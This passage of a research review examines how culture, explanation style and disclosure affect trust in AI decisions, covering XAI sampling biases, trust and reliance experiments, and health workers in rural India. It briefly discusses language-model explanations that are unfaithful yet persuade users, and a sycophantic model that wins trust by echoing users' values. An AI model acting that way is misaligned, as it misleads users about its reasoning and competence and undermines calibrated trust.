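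In 2006, researchers in Taiwan suspected that Morris and Peng's results came from an unusual sample and from stories that were not equivalent. When they balanced the nationality of the people in the stories and tested students who had stayed in Taiwan, they could not reproduce the finding. They also pointed out that attention to circumstances does not always make character seem less important. If a borrower repays on time after losing his job, anyone who notices the job loss will think better of his character. Their other study found that political allegiance affected people's explanations within a single culture. After Taiwan's 2000 presidential election, opponents of a losing candidate blamed his defeat on his personal qualities more than his supporters did.

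Collectivism is also an unreliable guide to how people explain behaviour. In a comparison with Korea, Japan, Britain and the United States, people from Mediterranean societies, including Egypt, stood out both for explaining behaviour by character and for feeling connected and committed to the people close to them. A designer who classed them as collectivist and therefore gave them explanations full of context would have misjudged how they explain behaviour.

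Many psychologists attribute the differences to thinking style. Analytic thinkers focus on separate objects and their properties, while holistic thinkers attend to the whole scene and the relations within it. The usual theory is that Westerners think more analytically and Easterners more holistically. But tests of almost 1,000 people in 11 countries found no clear divide of this kind, according to an account from the University of the Philippines. The tests measured how people process simple material, so they are stronger evidence against the general theory than against any finding about newspapers or murders.

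Some apparently cultural differences in how people explain behaviour may be responses to relational mobility, the ease with which people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Differences in relational mobility predicted how strongly people in the United States, Spain, Israel, Nigeria and Morocco tended to explain behaviour by character. Among Americans and Japanese, it predicted thinking style better than related cultural measures did, and experiments suggested that it was a cause. If so, someone who moves from a village to a large city may come to explain behaviour differently without changing nationality, language or religion.

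### Internalist and externalist explanations of AI

In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman draw on the older studies. Internalist explanations cite an agent's or model's inner states, and externalist ones cite roles, rules, norms or circumstances. AI explanations for ordinary users mostly describe what happened inside the model, and many use words for human mental states, such as "thinks" and "knows". Some researchers defend this by arguing that people in general explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. Peters and Carman dispute this generalisation. If many people in collectivist cultures prefer to hear about norms and circumstances, they may find internalist explanations unsatisfactory and trust them less.

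One of their examples comes from a learning program: "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise!" In their externalist version, the student instead reads that the exercise matched the level of most users like her. *Understanding AI outputs*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, uses the example of a flu diagnosis. The externalist version lists the patient's symptoms and refers to the diagnostic criteria on which the developers trained the system. The article compares this to explaining why someone stopped at a traffic light by citing the rules of the road.

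Peters and Carman present the preference as a hypothesis, inferred from how people explain human behaviour. They acknowledge that they have no data on how anyone responds to their paired messages.

The inference could fail for several reasons. One is that it depends heavily on whether people see an AI system as more like a person or more like a machine, because Morris and Peng's students disagreed about social events but agreed about physical ones. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* lists a study in which people from outside the West emphasised that virtual agents were artificial, while Western participants emphasised how human they seemed. People who see Teresa's loan model as a calculator might want the same explanation of it whether they live in Chicago or Mysore.

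Knowing that people in a culture prefer to explain behavior by circumstances rather than character also tells us little about how they explain it by beliefs, the kind of explanation that AI usually imitates. In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard (1997) illustrates the range of possible explanations with a woman who is jiggling her leg. She may be a nervous person, or she may want to lose weight and think that jiggling will help. She may be about to give a speech, her mother-in-law may be making her nervous, or she may have just had three cups of coffee. In some societies, people might suspect a ghost. Lillard observed that research had concentrated on traits and situations, and that nobody knew how often people in different cultures used the other kinds of explanation. When a program reports that it is "confident" about Nora, it describes its state during one decision,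 and no one would take this for a claim about its personality.

Ethnography shows that a group can pay little attention to inner states in general and still use them to explain something important. Lillard describes the Ilongot, a people in the Philippines, as more interested in social relations than in what goes on inside a person. Yet Ilongot men explained headhunting by the "heavy" feelings that made them want to kill.

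What counts as internal is also unclear when the agent is a machine. Peters and Carman class feature attributions as internalist because they describe the model's internal decision factors. But an attribution that traces the lender's refusal of Teresa to the money she sends to her parents is about her circumstances, and it resembles what Miller's participants in Mysore said about the unemployed man. It omits the lender's pass mark and the lender's reasons for choosing it.

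That omission may matter more in some places than in others. Morris, Menon and Ames, in *Culturally Conferred Conceptions of Agency*, argue that American culture sees mainly individuals as the ones who act, while other cultures see mainly groups, or nonhuman actors such as deities or fate. A borrower who sees the lender as the real actor would still want to know why the lender does this, even after learning a lot about its model. A page about the lender's policy would suit her better than a second attribution phrased without the word "thinks".

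Finally, people may differ in how much the cause of a decision matters to them. *Not That Important Why You Did It* compares how European Americans and people of Asian background, including Asian Americans, judge criminal offenders. The participants of Asian background relied less on the causes of the offence when they assigned blame, chose a punishment or estimated the risk of another crime. If the same were true of AI decisions, even a perfectly tailored explanation might do little to change some people's opinion of a loan refusal. It is far from certain that the finding applies to AI, however, because people may judge a lender's software quite differently from a criminal offender.

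### What AI researchers had tested by 2022

Peters and Carman also checked whether AI researchers had considered these questions. They searched three databases in July 2022 and analysed 206 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI decisions. Of these, 183 (88.8%) focused on internalist explanations. Only seven (3.4%) considered explanations that cited things like social rules, contexts or functions, and none compared how people respond to internalist and externalist versions.

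In 93.7% of the studies, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might limit how far their results applied. Almost half (48.1%) did not report which country or region their participants came from. Of the 107 that did, 81.3% sampled only WEIRD populations (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), which make up about 12% of humanity. The United States appeared in 53 studies, China in five and India in four.

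Narrow samples do little harm if researchers limit their conclusions to the people they tested, but 70.1% of the 107 studies drew broader conclusions. One paper concluded that "humans often fail to trust an AI when they should". The table compares the breadth of the studies' conclusions with that of their samples.

| Sample | Studies | Studies with a broad conclusion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 | 72% |
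| Mixed | 11 | 7 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 | 56% |

The last two rows contain too few studies for their percentages to be reliable. Still, if researchers had matched their conclusions to their samples, broad conclusions would have been most common in the mixed row. A statistical test found no sign that studies with broad conclusions had more diverse samples.

The 70.1% comes from a strict count, because a single unqualified sentence put a paper in the "broad" category. "Users prefer" is sometimes just a careless way of writing "our users preferred". Peters and Carman also concede that a broad conclusion may be correct. They object that researchers with good reasons to think culture irrelevant could have stated them, but hardly any did. Peters and Carman searched only for papers in English, so they may have missed relevant work, especially from China.

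Most of the literature reviews that Peters and Carman examined missed the problem. Of the 34 reviews, 28 did not mention that people's needs might vary with culture, and 32 did not comment on WEIRD sampling. Only one warned against overgeneralising from experiments, and it also overgeneralised some results.

### Thinking style, religion and politics

Later experiments have looked more closely at who prefers which AI explanation. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, studied programs that choose actions based on their goals and stored beliefs about their surroundings. A robot that turns a pancake could explain this by citing a belief (the underside is brown) or a goal (to cook both sides). The study's four scenarios involved diabetes, a firefighter, pancakes and shopping.

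Holistic thinkers tended to prefer explanations that cited goals, while analytic thinkers tended to prefer those that cited beliefs. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, level of education, some fields of study and political party. The researchers also examined social class but do not report that it made a difference. Some combinations of characteristics seemed important, but the researchers warn that too few participants shared each combination for the results to be reliable. A designer therefore could not use the study to choose an explanation for, say, religious women with engineering degrees.

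People within the same country differ in all these characteristics. This makes nationality seem less distinctive, but it does not show that religion or politics matters as much. To compare their effects, researchers would have to measure all of them, along with nationality, in the same people across several countries. Peters and Carman recommend a similar approach, in which researchers would ask participants about their nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and relevant values, then calculate which of these best predicts how people respond to an explanation.

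A follow-up in the same year, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, belongs to a cross-cultural project but reports only the British sample of 468 people. Participants read about 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated from 1 to 7 how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. Each explanation gave the robot's belief, its goal, or both, or only restated the action. The researchers divided participants into four groups and gave each group a different kind of explanation for each action, so that a preference for certain actions would not look like a preference for certain explanations.

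People rated explanations that gave both the belief and the goal as the most useful overall. Those with a favourable attitude to the robot found every kind of explanation more useful. People's tendency to see causes in character, or in the interaction between character and situation, was related to their ratings of only some kinds of explanation.

Internalist and externalist explanations can be hard to tell apart. One of the belief explanations is that the robot prepared a meal because it was close to a usual mealtime. Kopecka and colleagues class this as a belief because the robot's program has to represent the time to act on it, but a reader would probably take it as a remark about the time of day. Adding "the robot believed that" would make it sound internalist without changing the information.

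The two studies are also a reason for caution about predictions from psychological theory. Kopecka and colleagues had reason to expect holistic thinkers to prefer explanations that cite beliefs, because beliefs often describe the surroundings, which holistic thinkers pay attention to. But their earlier results had pointed the other way, so they registered no prediction about the direction before collecting the new data. Peters and Carman similarly predict which AI explanations people will like from how they think about causes.

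Preferences for explanations may also depend on the decision being explained. Ahn and colleagues (2025) study how a person's traits, the type of explanation and the decision's context together affect how people value explanations, using a refused loan as an example. These traits include decision-making style, which varies among people who share a culture. Someone who is content with "it was close to a usual mealtime" from a kitchen robot might expect a much fuller explanation from a bank.

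### Should explanations differ by culture?

Even a real difference between countries could be a poor basis for deciding what to tell an individual. Suppose researchers measured how much people value context in an explanation, and the average in one country was half a standard deviation higher than in another, which psychologists usually call a medium difference. If the scores in both countries follow a bell curve with the same spread, a random person from the first country would outscore a random person from the second only about 64% of the time. In a sample with equal numbers from each country, nationality would account for about 6% of the variation in scores. Taras and colleagues similarly found that most variation in work-related values lies within countries.

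Asking people about their values might not solve the problem either, because a pattern across countries need not hold among people within each country. For example, people in more collectivist countries could want more context on average, even if the most collectivist people in each country want no more of it than their neighbours do.

Peters and Carman recognise that their categories could stereotype people. They suggest that researchers might stop dividing cultures into collectivist and individualist, and instead study when people from various backgrounds are satisfied with an explanation. Their hypothesis might justify an experiment in Mysore, but not giving Teresa a different letter because of her surname.

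The danger is greatest when the versions contain different information. In one of Peters and Carman's examples, an externalist explanation attributes an output to classification rules that specify it for a given input. Suppose Teresa's lender guessed that she came from a collectivist culture and told her only that its rules required a score of 60. If it assumed another applicant was an individualist, it might tell him how many points he lost for each item in his file. Only he could then contest the decision, although the lender might sincerely believe that it had respected Teresa's culture.

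Defenders of tailoring can fairly reply that giving everyone the same explanation is not neutral if researchers developed and tested it mostly on Americans and Europeans, because everyone else then has to adapt to it. But this is at least as good a reason to change the standard explanation as to sort customers by culture. A lender could tell every applicant which facts in their file mattered, what rule it applied to those facts and why it has that rule. This would fit Choi and colleagues' view that East Asians want context as well as an account of the person. The British ratings also offer some support, though they only show that people liked it when a household robot gave both a belief and a goal. A fuller explanation would take longer to read, and some applicants would ignore most of it.

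Wording leaves more room for differences. Peters and Carman cite studies in which East Asian participants preferred indirect advice, such as "Drinking water may alleviate headaches", to direct advice such as "Drink water." Teresa's lender could let her choose between a blunt letter and a gentler one, as long as both state how many points she lost for supporting her parents.

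## Controlled experiments on explanations and trust

Teresa's lender could test whether explaining its refusals makes applicants trust it more by sending explanations to a random half of them and giving everyone the same questionnaire afterwards. Because the split is random, any difference between the halves that is too large to be chance must come from the explanations. Researchers have run many experiments like this, though usually with online volunteers who have no loan at stake.

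The experiments measure trust in different ways. Some measure stated trust by asking participants how much they trust a system. Others measure reliance by counting how often participants follow the system's advice. To measure calibration, researchers have to include some wrong advice and check whether participants reject it while still accepting the right advice. An explanation could raise stated trust and reliance without improving calibration, and much of the evidence suggests that this happens.

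### What people say about their trust

In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between a system's explainability and its users' trust. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the only or main factor. However, the correlation doesn't establish that explainability causes trust, because people who already like a system may find its explanations clearer.

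Experiments that add an explanation give better evidence of whether explanations cause trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations in software that suggests which settings to try next when each trial is costly. Participants reported more trust whether the explanation came as rules, a picture or ordinary language. With rules, the average total on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9, or about 0.4 standard deviations. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review covering 20 papers on explainability, describes gains from heatmaps in complex visual tasks, but also experiments in which explanations left trust unchanged and cases where several explanations at once overloaded people.

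When explanations raise stated trust, they may do so mainly by making people feel they understand the system. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated a system after seeing charts about its decisions, either alone or with a language model's written explanation of them. Adding the explanation raised stated trust by 0.255 points. Of that increase, 0.239 points were associated with a rise in how well participants thought they understood the system, and the rest was indistinguishable from zero.

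A false explanation can create the same feeling. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues on language models' answers. Users who saw one kind of explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones. If Elena's son said he trusted the hospital's assistant more after reading its reasons, that would not be evidence that the reasons were true.

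### What people do with the advice

People who say they trust a system tend to follow it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) groups users' decisions by the level of trust they had last reported. The higher the level, the more often users switched to the AI's answer, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 depending on the task. These correlations are between group averages, so they would be lower for individuals. Users with the most trust accepted wrong advice most often, and those with little trust rejected correct advice more often.

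Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether explanations change how much people actually rely on a model. The 236 participants estimated house prices with a model's help and received point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, feature importance scores, or no explanation. A point counterfactual gives a single alternative, for example that the model would have predicted a higher price for a house of 120 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 110 to 130 square metres. At the end, participants chose for each house whether to submit their own estimate or the model's.

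Only the group given intervals chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations. That effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house. The point counterfactual, the type of explanation that the CJEU suggested might be enough for CK, had no significant effect on reliance.

Participants given intervals also made better estimates while they could see the model's prediction. But no explanation measurably helped people guess what the model would predict for a new house, even though they came to rely on it more. Relying on the model was mostly sensible, because participants made larger errors on their own. The experiment did not test whether they could tell which of the model's predictions were bad.

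### Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that did test this. About half used a pair of measures that start from the person's own first answer:

- Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the right answer when she was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she was right and the AI was wrong.

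Suppose a doctor starts out wrong in 20 cases where the AI is right, and right in 10 cases where the AI is wrong. Without explanations, she switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 20 cases and keeps her own in 4 of the 10, so she makes 19 correct decisions. With explanations, she switches in 18 of the 20 and keeps her own answer in 2 of the 10, so she makes 20. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would call the explanations a success, even though the doctor now follows the AI's mistakes in 8 of the 10 cases instead of 6.

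Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis list explanations based on features or on similar examples as having no effect on it. Measures that made people think harder, such as asking for a second opinion, did better. Of the 22 studies, 20 used laypeople or crowd workers, so the results may not apply to loan officers or oncologists.

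Explanations also seem to have only a small effect on accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles. People did better with an explained AI than with no AI, but in comparisons involving 7,706 participants, explanations added little to the AI's advice alone. The type of explanation made no significant difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

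One reason for the small gains is that explanations often make people more willing to accept advice in general. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so the improvement is not evidence that they got better at spotting errors. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found no evidence that explanations helped people calibrate their trust, although showing them the model's confidence did affect their trust. It also points out that trusting an AI more in general improves decisions when the AI is much better than the person.

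Palod and colleagues studied language models, whose explanations are more fluent than a list of feature scores. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each participant judged eight answers and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups of 25 saw different material. The last column below is the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted.

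| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

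Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation. They suggest that these participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

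Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgments. Chance could produce a gap of about 14 points between two groups, so the experiment does not establish that one-sided arguments are harmful or that two-sided ones are helpful. A 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues also describe, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while showing sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers.

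Participants also rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83% of ratings favourable, against 56.5% for the full reasoning. This result bears directly on faithfulness, because the one-sided arguments had the least to do with how the answers came about. A different model from the one that produced the answers had written them afterwards.

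### People who have to live with the decision

Participants in these experiments receive advice, as Elena's doctor does. Nora and Teresa received decisions, and nobody asked whether they wanted to rely on them. For people in their position, the closest thing to trust may be believing that the decision was just.

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) used scenarios about automated decisions, such as those on loans and insurance, to compare four styles of explanation: how much each input counted, what change would have altered the result, a similar past case, and statistics about people in the same categories. The style affected judgments of justice mainly when the same participant saw several styles. When each participant saw only one, differences between the scenarios obscured any effect of the explanation.

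A refused applicant gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with. If researchers showed Teresa an explanation that cites the model's workings next to one that cites the lender's rules, she might clearly prefer one, yet either on its own might have left her with the same opinion of the refusal. A preference in a side-by-side comparison would therefore not prove that the preferred explanation earns more trust, which matters for Peters and Carman's hypothesis about internalist and externalist explanations.

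### Experiments in several countries

Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, analysed answers from 1,921 people in 20 countries. Participants read 12 scenarios in which someone uses an algorithm. Six had low stakes, such as choosing a restaurant, and six had high stakes, such as hiring staff or deciding which patients to treat first. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the algorithm and recommend it. A random half read an extra sentence of explanation in the low-stakes scenarios, and the other half read one in the high-stakes scenarios.

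The extra sentence made no significant difference overall (p = 0.34), but it explained very little. In the hiring scenario, it stated that the software used clustering techniques and had predicted well when selecting candidates. Nora would have learned nothing from it about her short stay in her last job or the firm's pass mark. The sentence is closer to a seller's assurance than to an explanation of why the system produced a given output, so the experiment is weak evidence that explanations don't matter. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suspect that the jargon was too difficult.

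In low-stakes scenarios, the sentence did seem to raise ratings from people who knew some statistics. Participants took a 14-question statistics test, and the study's fitted model implies that the sentence raised ratings by about 0.26 points for someone with a perfect score and lowered them by about 0.11 for someone who got every question wrong.

Average trust ratings also differed between countries, with Japan 0.24 points below Armenia, for example. But the analysis had no term for whether the sentence's effect varied by country, so it cannot show whether explanations affect trust differently across cultures. The researchers have published their data, and someone could add that term, but the samples would limit what it showed. The United States had more than 300 participants, while Colombia had about 24 and Turkey about 13. The median age was 19 in India and 35.5 in Armenia.

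Said, Kang and Potinteu addressed the question more directly in *The Influence of Content and Explainability*. They asked a quota sample of 297 people in Germany and South Korea to evaluate ExplainitAI, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They varied the topic and one aspect of explainability, the contextual information that came with the chatbot's content. Koreans trusted the chatbot more than Germans did. In the combined sample, people trusted it less on socially contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment.

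Said and colleagues also report that country, topic and explanation interacted, meaning that the effect of each depended on the others. This kind of result would show that culture changes what explanations do, but their conference abstract does not give the size or direction of the interactions. A designer could not tell from it whether to give Koreans more context than Germans, or on which topics.

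Experiments on other chatbot features show that effects sometimes differ between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that design choices that build trust in some populations may undermine it in others. But in *CompanionSim* (2026), people in four countries reacted similarly when a chatbot behaved like a companion, although their general opinions of chatbots differed considerably and were most favorable in Nigeria.

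### Why a difference between cultures is hard to detect

To show that an explanation works differently in two countries, a researcher has to estimate its effect in each and compare the estimates. Each estimate contains random error, and the comparison combines the errors from both.

Suppose a study divides its participants equally into four cells: Germans with an explanation, Germans without, Koreans with and Koreans without. Let *n* be the number of people in each cell, and measure effects in standard deviations of trust. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. The smallest effects that they can detect with that power are then about

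average effect of explaining: 2.8 × √(1/n)

difference between the effects in the two countries: 2.8 × √(4/n)

The smallest detectable difference between countries is always twice the smallest detectable average effect. With 297 people, *n* is about 74, so the study could detect an average effect of about 0.33 standard deviations, but only a difference between countries of about 0.65. This calculation is only an illustration, as the actual design of Said and colleagues also involved several topics. A difference of 0.65 would be larger than the entire effect of adding rules in the experiment on software settings, which was about 0.4.

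Real differences are probably smaller. If an explanation raised trust by 0.30 standard deviations in Germany and 0.15 in Korea, it would work twice as well in Germany, which a company would want to know. The study of 297 people would have about a 10% chance of detecting that difference. An 80% chance would require about 5,600 people. The explainability papers in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* had 285 participants on average, and the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309.

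In small studies, an effect can also be statistically significant in one country and not in another even when the true effects are identical. Suppose the estimated effect is 0.40 in Germany, which is significant with cells of this size, and 0.20 in Korea, which is not. This wouldn't show that explanations build trust among Germans but not among Koreans, because chance could easily produce a difference of 0.20 between the estimates. The same caution applies to Röber and colleagues' claim that intervals are superior to other explanations. Intervals did better than no explanation, and point counterfactuals did not, but the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the types of explanation with each other on the accuracy of people's estimates.

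Questionnaires also limit how far ratings can rise, and larger samples don't solve this. If Koreans already rate a chatbot at 4.5 out of 5 and Germans at 3, an explanation can raise the Korean average by at most half a point, so it will look less effective in Korea even if it impresses both groups equally. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) illustrates the same problem with behaviour instead of ratings. Japanese participants kept more of an AI's draft when it left more to context, a style the study associates with Japan (a score of 0.904, against 0.869 for a more explicit draft). Americans showed no significant preference for the explicit style, but they scored above 0.93 with either draft, which left little room for a difference.

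Researchers could get more precise results from the same number of people by showing each participant both versions, with and without the explanation, and comparing that person's responses. But Binns and colleagues found that people who see several versions may react to contrasts they would never notice in ordinary life.

Andor (2026), in *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, registered an experiment with 9,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, Spain and Germany. Another participant or an AI chooses a lottery for them, and they decide whether to overrule the choice. Some participants receive an explanation from the AI, either before or after its choice. The registration, last updated in January 2026, contains no results.

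If each country gets an equal share of every group, about 840 people per country will get no explanation from the AI and another 840 will get one beforehand. That would be enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations between two countries on a continuous measure. The task also involves a value judgment, because the lotteries differ in risk as well as expected winnings, so choosing one requires judging how much risk is worth bearing. However, all three countries are Western, so the experiment could not test the contrast between collectivist and individualist cultures that interests Peters and Carman.

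*Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026), from the Worldwide Universities Network (WUN), describes a planned online experiment that would include more distant cultures. It will run in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America, with partners in Indonesia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada. Half the participants will ask ordinary ChatGPT questions about health, education and mental health, and the other half will use a version that also shows a confidence level and the reasons for its answer. The stated aim is calibrated trust, but the planned outcome measures are questionnaires about trust, understanding, confidence and intention to use AI. These can show whether explanations raised trust in each region, but the researchers would also need to record which answers were right to tell whether the increase was justified.

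### Trust in a system whose values people reject

Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, tested whether people trust a system more when it shares their values. Each of 89 participants worked with five software agents in a story about rescuing a hostage. The researchers designed the agents to match the participant's values to different degrees. Participants gave higher trust ratings to agents whose values they saw as closer to their own.

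If this holds more widely, a developer who discloses a system's values will gain some people's trust and lose others'. Suppose Elena's hospital publishes a page stating that its assistant puts a competent patient's access to information above her relatives' wishes. Before reading it, everyone rates their trust at 5 out of 10. Afterwards, people who agree with the ranking rate their trust at 6.5, and people who reject it rate theirs at 3. If 60% of readers agree, the average becomes 5.1. A researcher who looked only at the average would report that disclosure had almost no effect, even though every reader's rating changed.

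With the same numbers, a difference in values between countries can look like a difference in how explanations work across cultures. The page would raise average trust to 5.8 in a country where 80% of people agree with the ranking, and lower it to about 4.1 in one where 30% agree. Readers in both countries would have understood the page equally well and reacted to it in the same way, given their values, but someone comparing the averages might infer that people in the second country dislike explanations or prefer a different style. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask participants about their values before showing them the explanation.

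Whether the son's lower trust counts as a failure depends on what he had trusted the assistant to do. By his standard, an assistant performs badly if it advises doctors to tell dying patients the truth over their families' objections, so his earlier rating of 5 was too high and the page made his trust more accurate. But he has no new reason to doubt what the assistant says about drug doses, where he and the designers want the same thing.

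A better test of disclosure would therefore measure which kinds of advice people trust less afterwards. Researchers could give the son ten cases in which a patient's wishes conflict with her family's, and ten about dangerous drug combinations. Suppose he follows the assistant in eight cases of each kind before he reads the page. If he then follows it in only three of the family cases but still in eight of the drug cases, disclosure has worked. If he follows it in only three of each, he has let a moral disagreement distort his judgment of its medical knowledge, which could harm a patient. Someone who agrees with the assistant's values could also make the opposite error and accept its advice on drugs too easily. A sycophantic model, which echoes its users' values, could earn trust this way without being any good at medicine.

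A hospital could object that the assistant's ranking is correct, so it is bad for anyone to trust it less. The objection is stronger if a manager who prefers to hire men stops trusting a recruitment system because he learns that it ignores gender. His employer is unlikely to welcome this. But the manager now correctly believes that the system will not do what he wants, and his employer can still require him to use it. Calibrated trust does not show whose values are right, so the hospital would still owe the son a justification for its ranking.

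Some evidence suggests that candour about a system's weaknesses can help people calibrate their trust in it. In a later experiment on "integrity-based" explanations, Mehrotra and colleagues had 160 people estimate the calories in meals with an AI agent's help. Participants' trust was appropriate more often when the agent's explanations mentioned possible biases in its data or algorithm than when they described its abilities or how it reached its decisions. This supports publishing a system's values only indirectly, because a possible bias in calorie estimates is much less divisive than a ranking of autonomy over family.

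A company that judges its explanations by average stated trust has a reason to leave out any value that a large minority rejects, or to describe it so vaguely that nobody objects. It might also treat the lower trust that Said and colleagues found on topics like migration as a defect to fix, even though users may be right to trust the chatbot less on such topics. People within both Germany and South Korea disagree about migration, and a chatbot's answer about it is more likely than an answer about films to contain a value judgment that some of them reject.

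## Interviews, field studies and surveys in different countries

Outside rich countries, researchers have studied few people who use AI explanations in their work. A health worker who brings an AI diagnosis to a family's home, for example, has to act on it and probably answer questions about it, while a volunteer in an online experiment only has to rate an explanation. In *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022) searched for work on explainable AI in developing regions and found 16 papers, all from 2019 to 2021. They estimate that about 18,000 papers on explainable AI appeared in those three years.

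Thirteen of the 16 papers applied a technical method, usually one such as SHAP or LIME. Only three involved the people the system was for, and only one tested its system with them. Much of this work explained data to researchers. One paper, for example, used SHAP to study employment among Indian women and found that caste had become a weaker predictor of whether younger women had a job. By contrast, IBM researchers in India built a tool to forecast clothing sales in consultation with designers and buyers at a fashion house, who later said the tool made trends easier to understand. The review covered only papers in English, so it may have missed work from Latin America in particular.

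Okolo and Lin (2024), in *Practitioner Perspectives on Model Explainability in AI for Social Good*, interviewed 12 people who build AI for social projects, mostly in the Global South. Most knew about explainable AI, but many did not use it, so developers' lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason for the gap.

### Health workers in rural India

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, interviewed 35 female community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh. They had 14 years of experience on average, and 28 had no more than a high school education. Each used a tablet app to photograph a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. The app appeared to diagnose jaundice, but it had no model and showed predictions the researchers had chosen in advance. It then showed simplified LIME and SHAP explanations in Hindi, which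 marked the parts of the baby's body that had supposedly most influenced the prediction.

Most of the workers had never heard of AI, so they compared the app to devices they already used, such as thermometers. "How can I tell how these machines work?" one asked. "They just do." They treated its prediction as a measurement, and another worker said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation conflicted with what they knew about jaundice, they doubted themselves rather than the app.

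The workers also misread the explanations as showing which body parts had jaundice, when they showed which parts the imaginary model had used as evidence. Yellow hands and feet are a sign of a severe case, so a foot that isn't yellow is evidence that the case is only moderate. The workers knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but an explanation led one of them to conclude that there was less jaundice in the foot than elsewhere.

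Some of the confusion came from local colour conventions and language. In the public health materials these workers knew, green meant safe, yellow meant warning and red meant danger. The researchers had removed red from the charts on the advice of a local organisation, but the remaining colours still misled people. The closest Hindi word to "predicted" also suggests a prophecy, and one worker inferred that the app was uncertain and that a doctor would give the real diagnosis, which was more accurate than what most of her colleagues believed. Replacing the colours with outlines or shapes and adding written labels helped a few workers.

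Other mistakes probably had little to do with India. Only one of the 35 workers used the colour scale effectively, and one read "95% confidence" as a body temperature in Fahrenheit. The lawyers in the study by Górski and his colleague were also unsure how to interpret the highlighted passages they were shown. Okolo and colleagues had no comparison group in another country, so they could not separate the effects of culture from those of schooling, language or unfamiliarity with charts.

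Even so, the workers strongly favoured explanations. They wanted the app to show them which symptoms its diagnosis was based on, so that they could learn to recognise jaundice and tell parents what to look for. They cared more about what a device did than how it worked. They also expected explanations to make families trust both the app and the workers, by showing that the diagnosis was not arbitrary. They may have felt some pressure to be positive, because a staff member from the organisation that had recruited them was in the room.

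The hope of winning families' trust is understandable, but it is close to what Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear, which is that explanations will mainly add to an organisation's authority. Most of the workers already trusted the app, and Okolo and colleagues report that the explanations reinforced this trust even though the workers had misunderstood them. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), on a chatbot that trains Indian health workers in communication, treats their tendency to defer to AI as a reason to think carefully about how to present the chatbot to them.

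A worker who receives an explanation must also decide how much of it to pass on. One worker said that explaining too much would make villagers worry or panic, a concern Elena's son would recognise. Even if the app's designers make its reasoning clear to the worker, the baby's parents might hear almost none of it.

### What people want to know

People who ask for an explanation may want to know which factors the model used, what the system is for, who is responsible for it, or whom they can appeal to. The Indian health workers mostly wanted to know the factors, explained in medical terms, while people elsewhere have asked for other things. The health workers were used to letting doctors interpret detailed test results.

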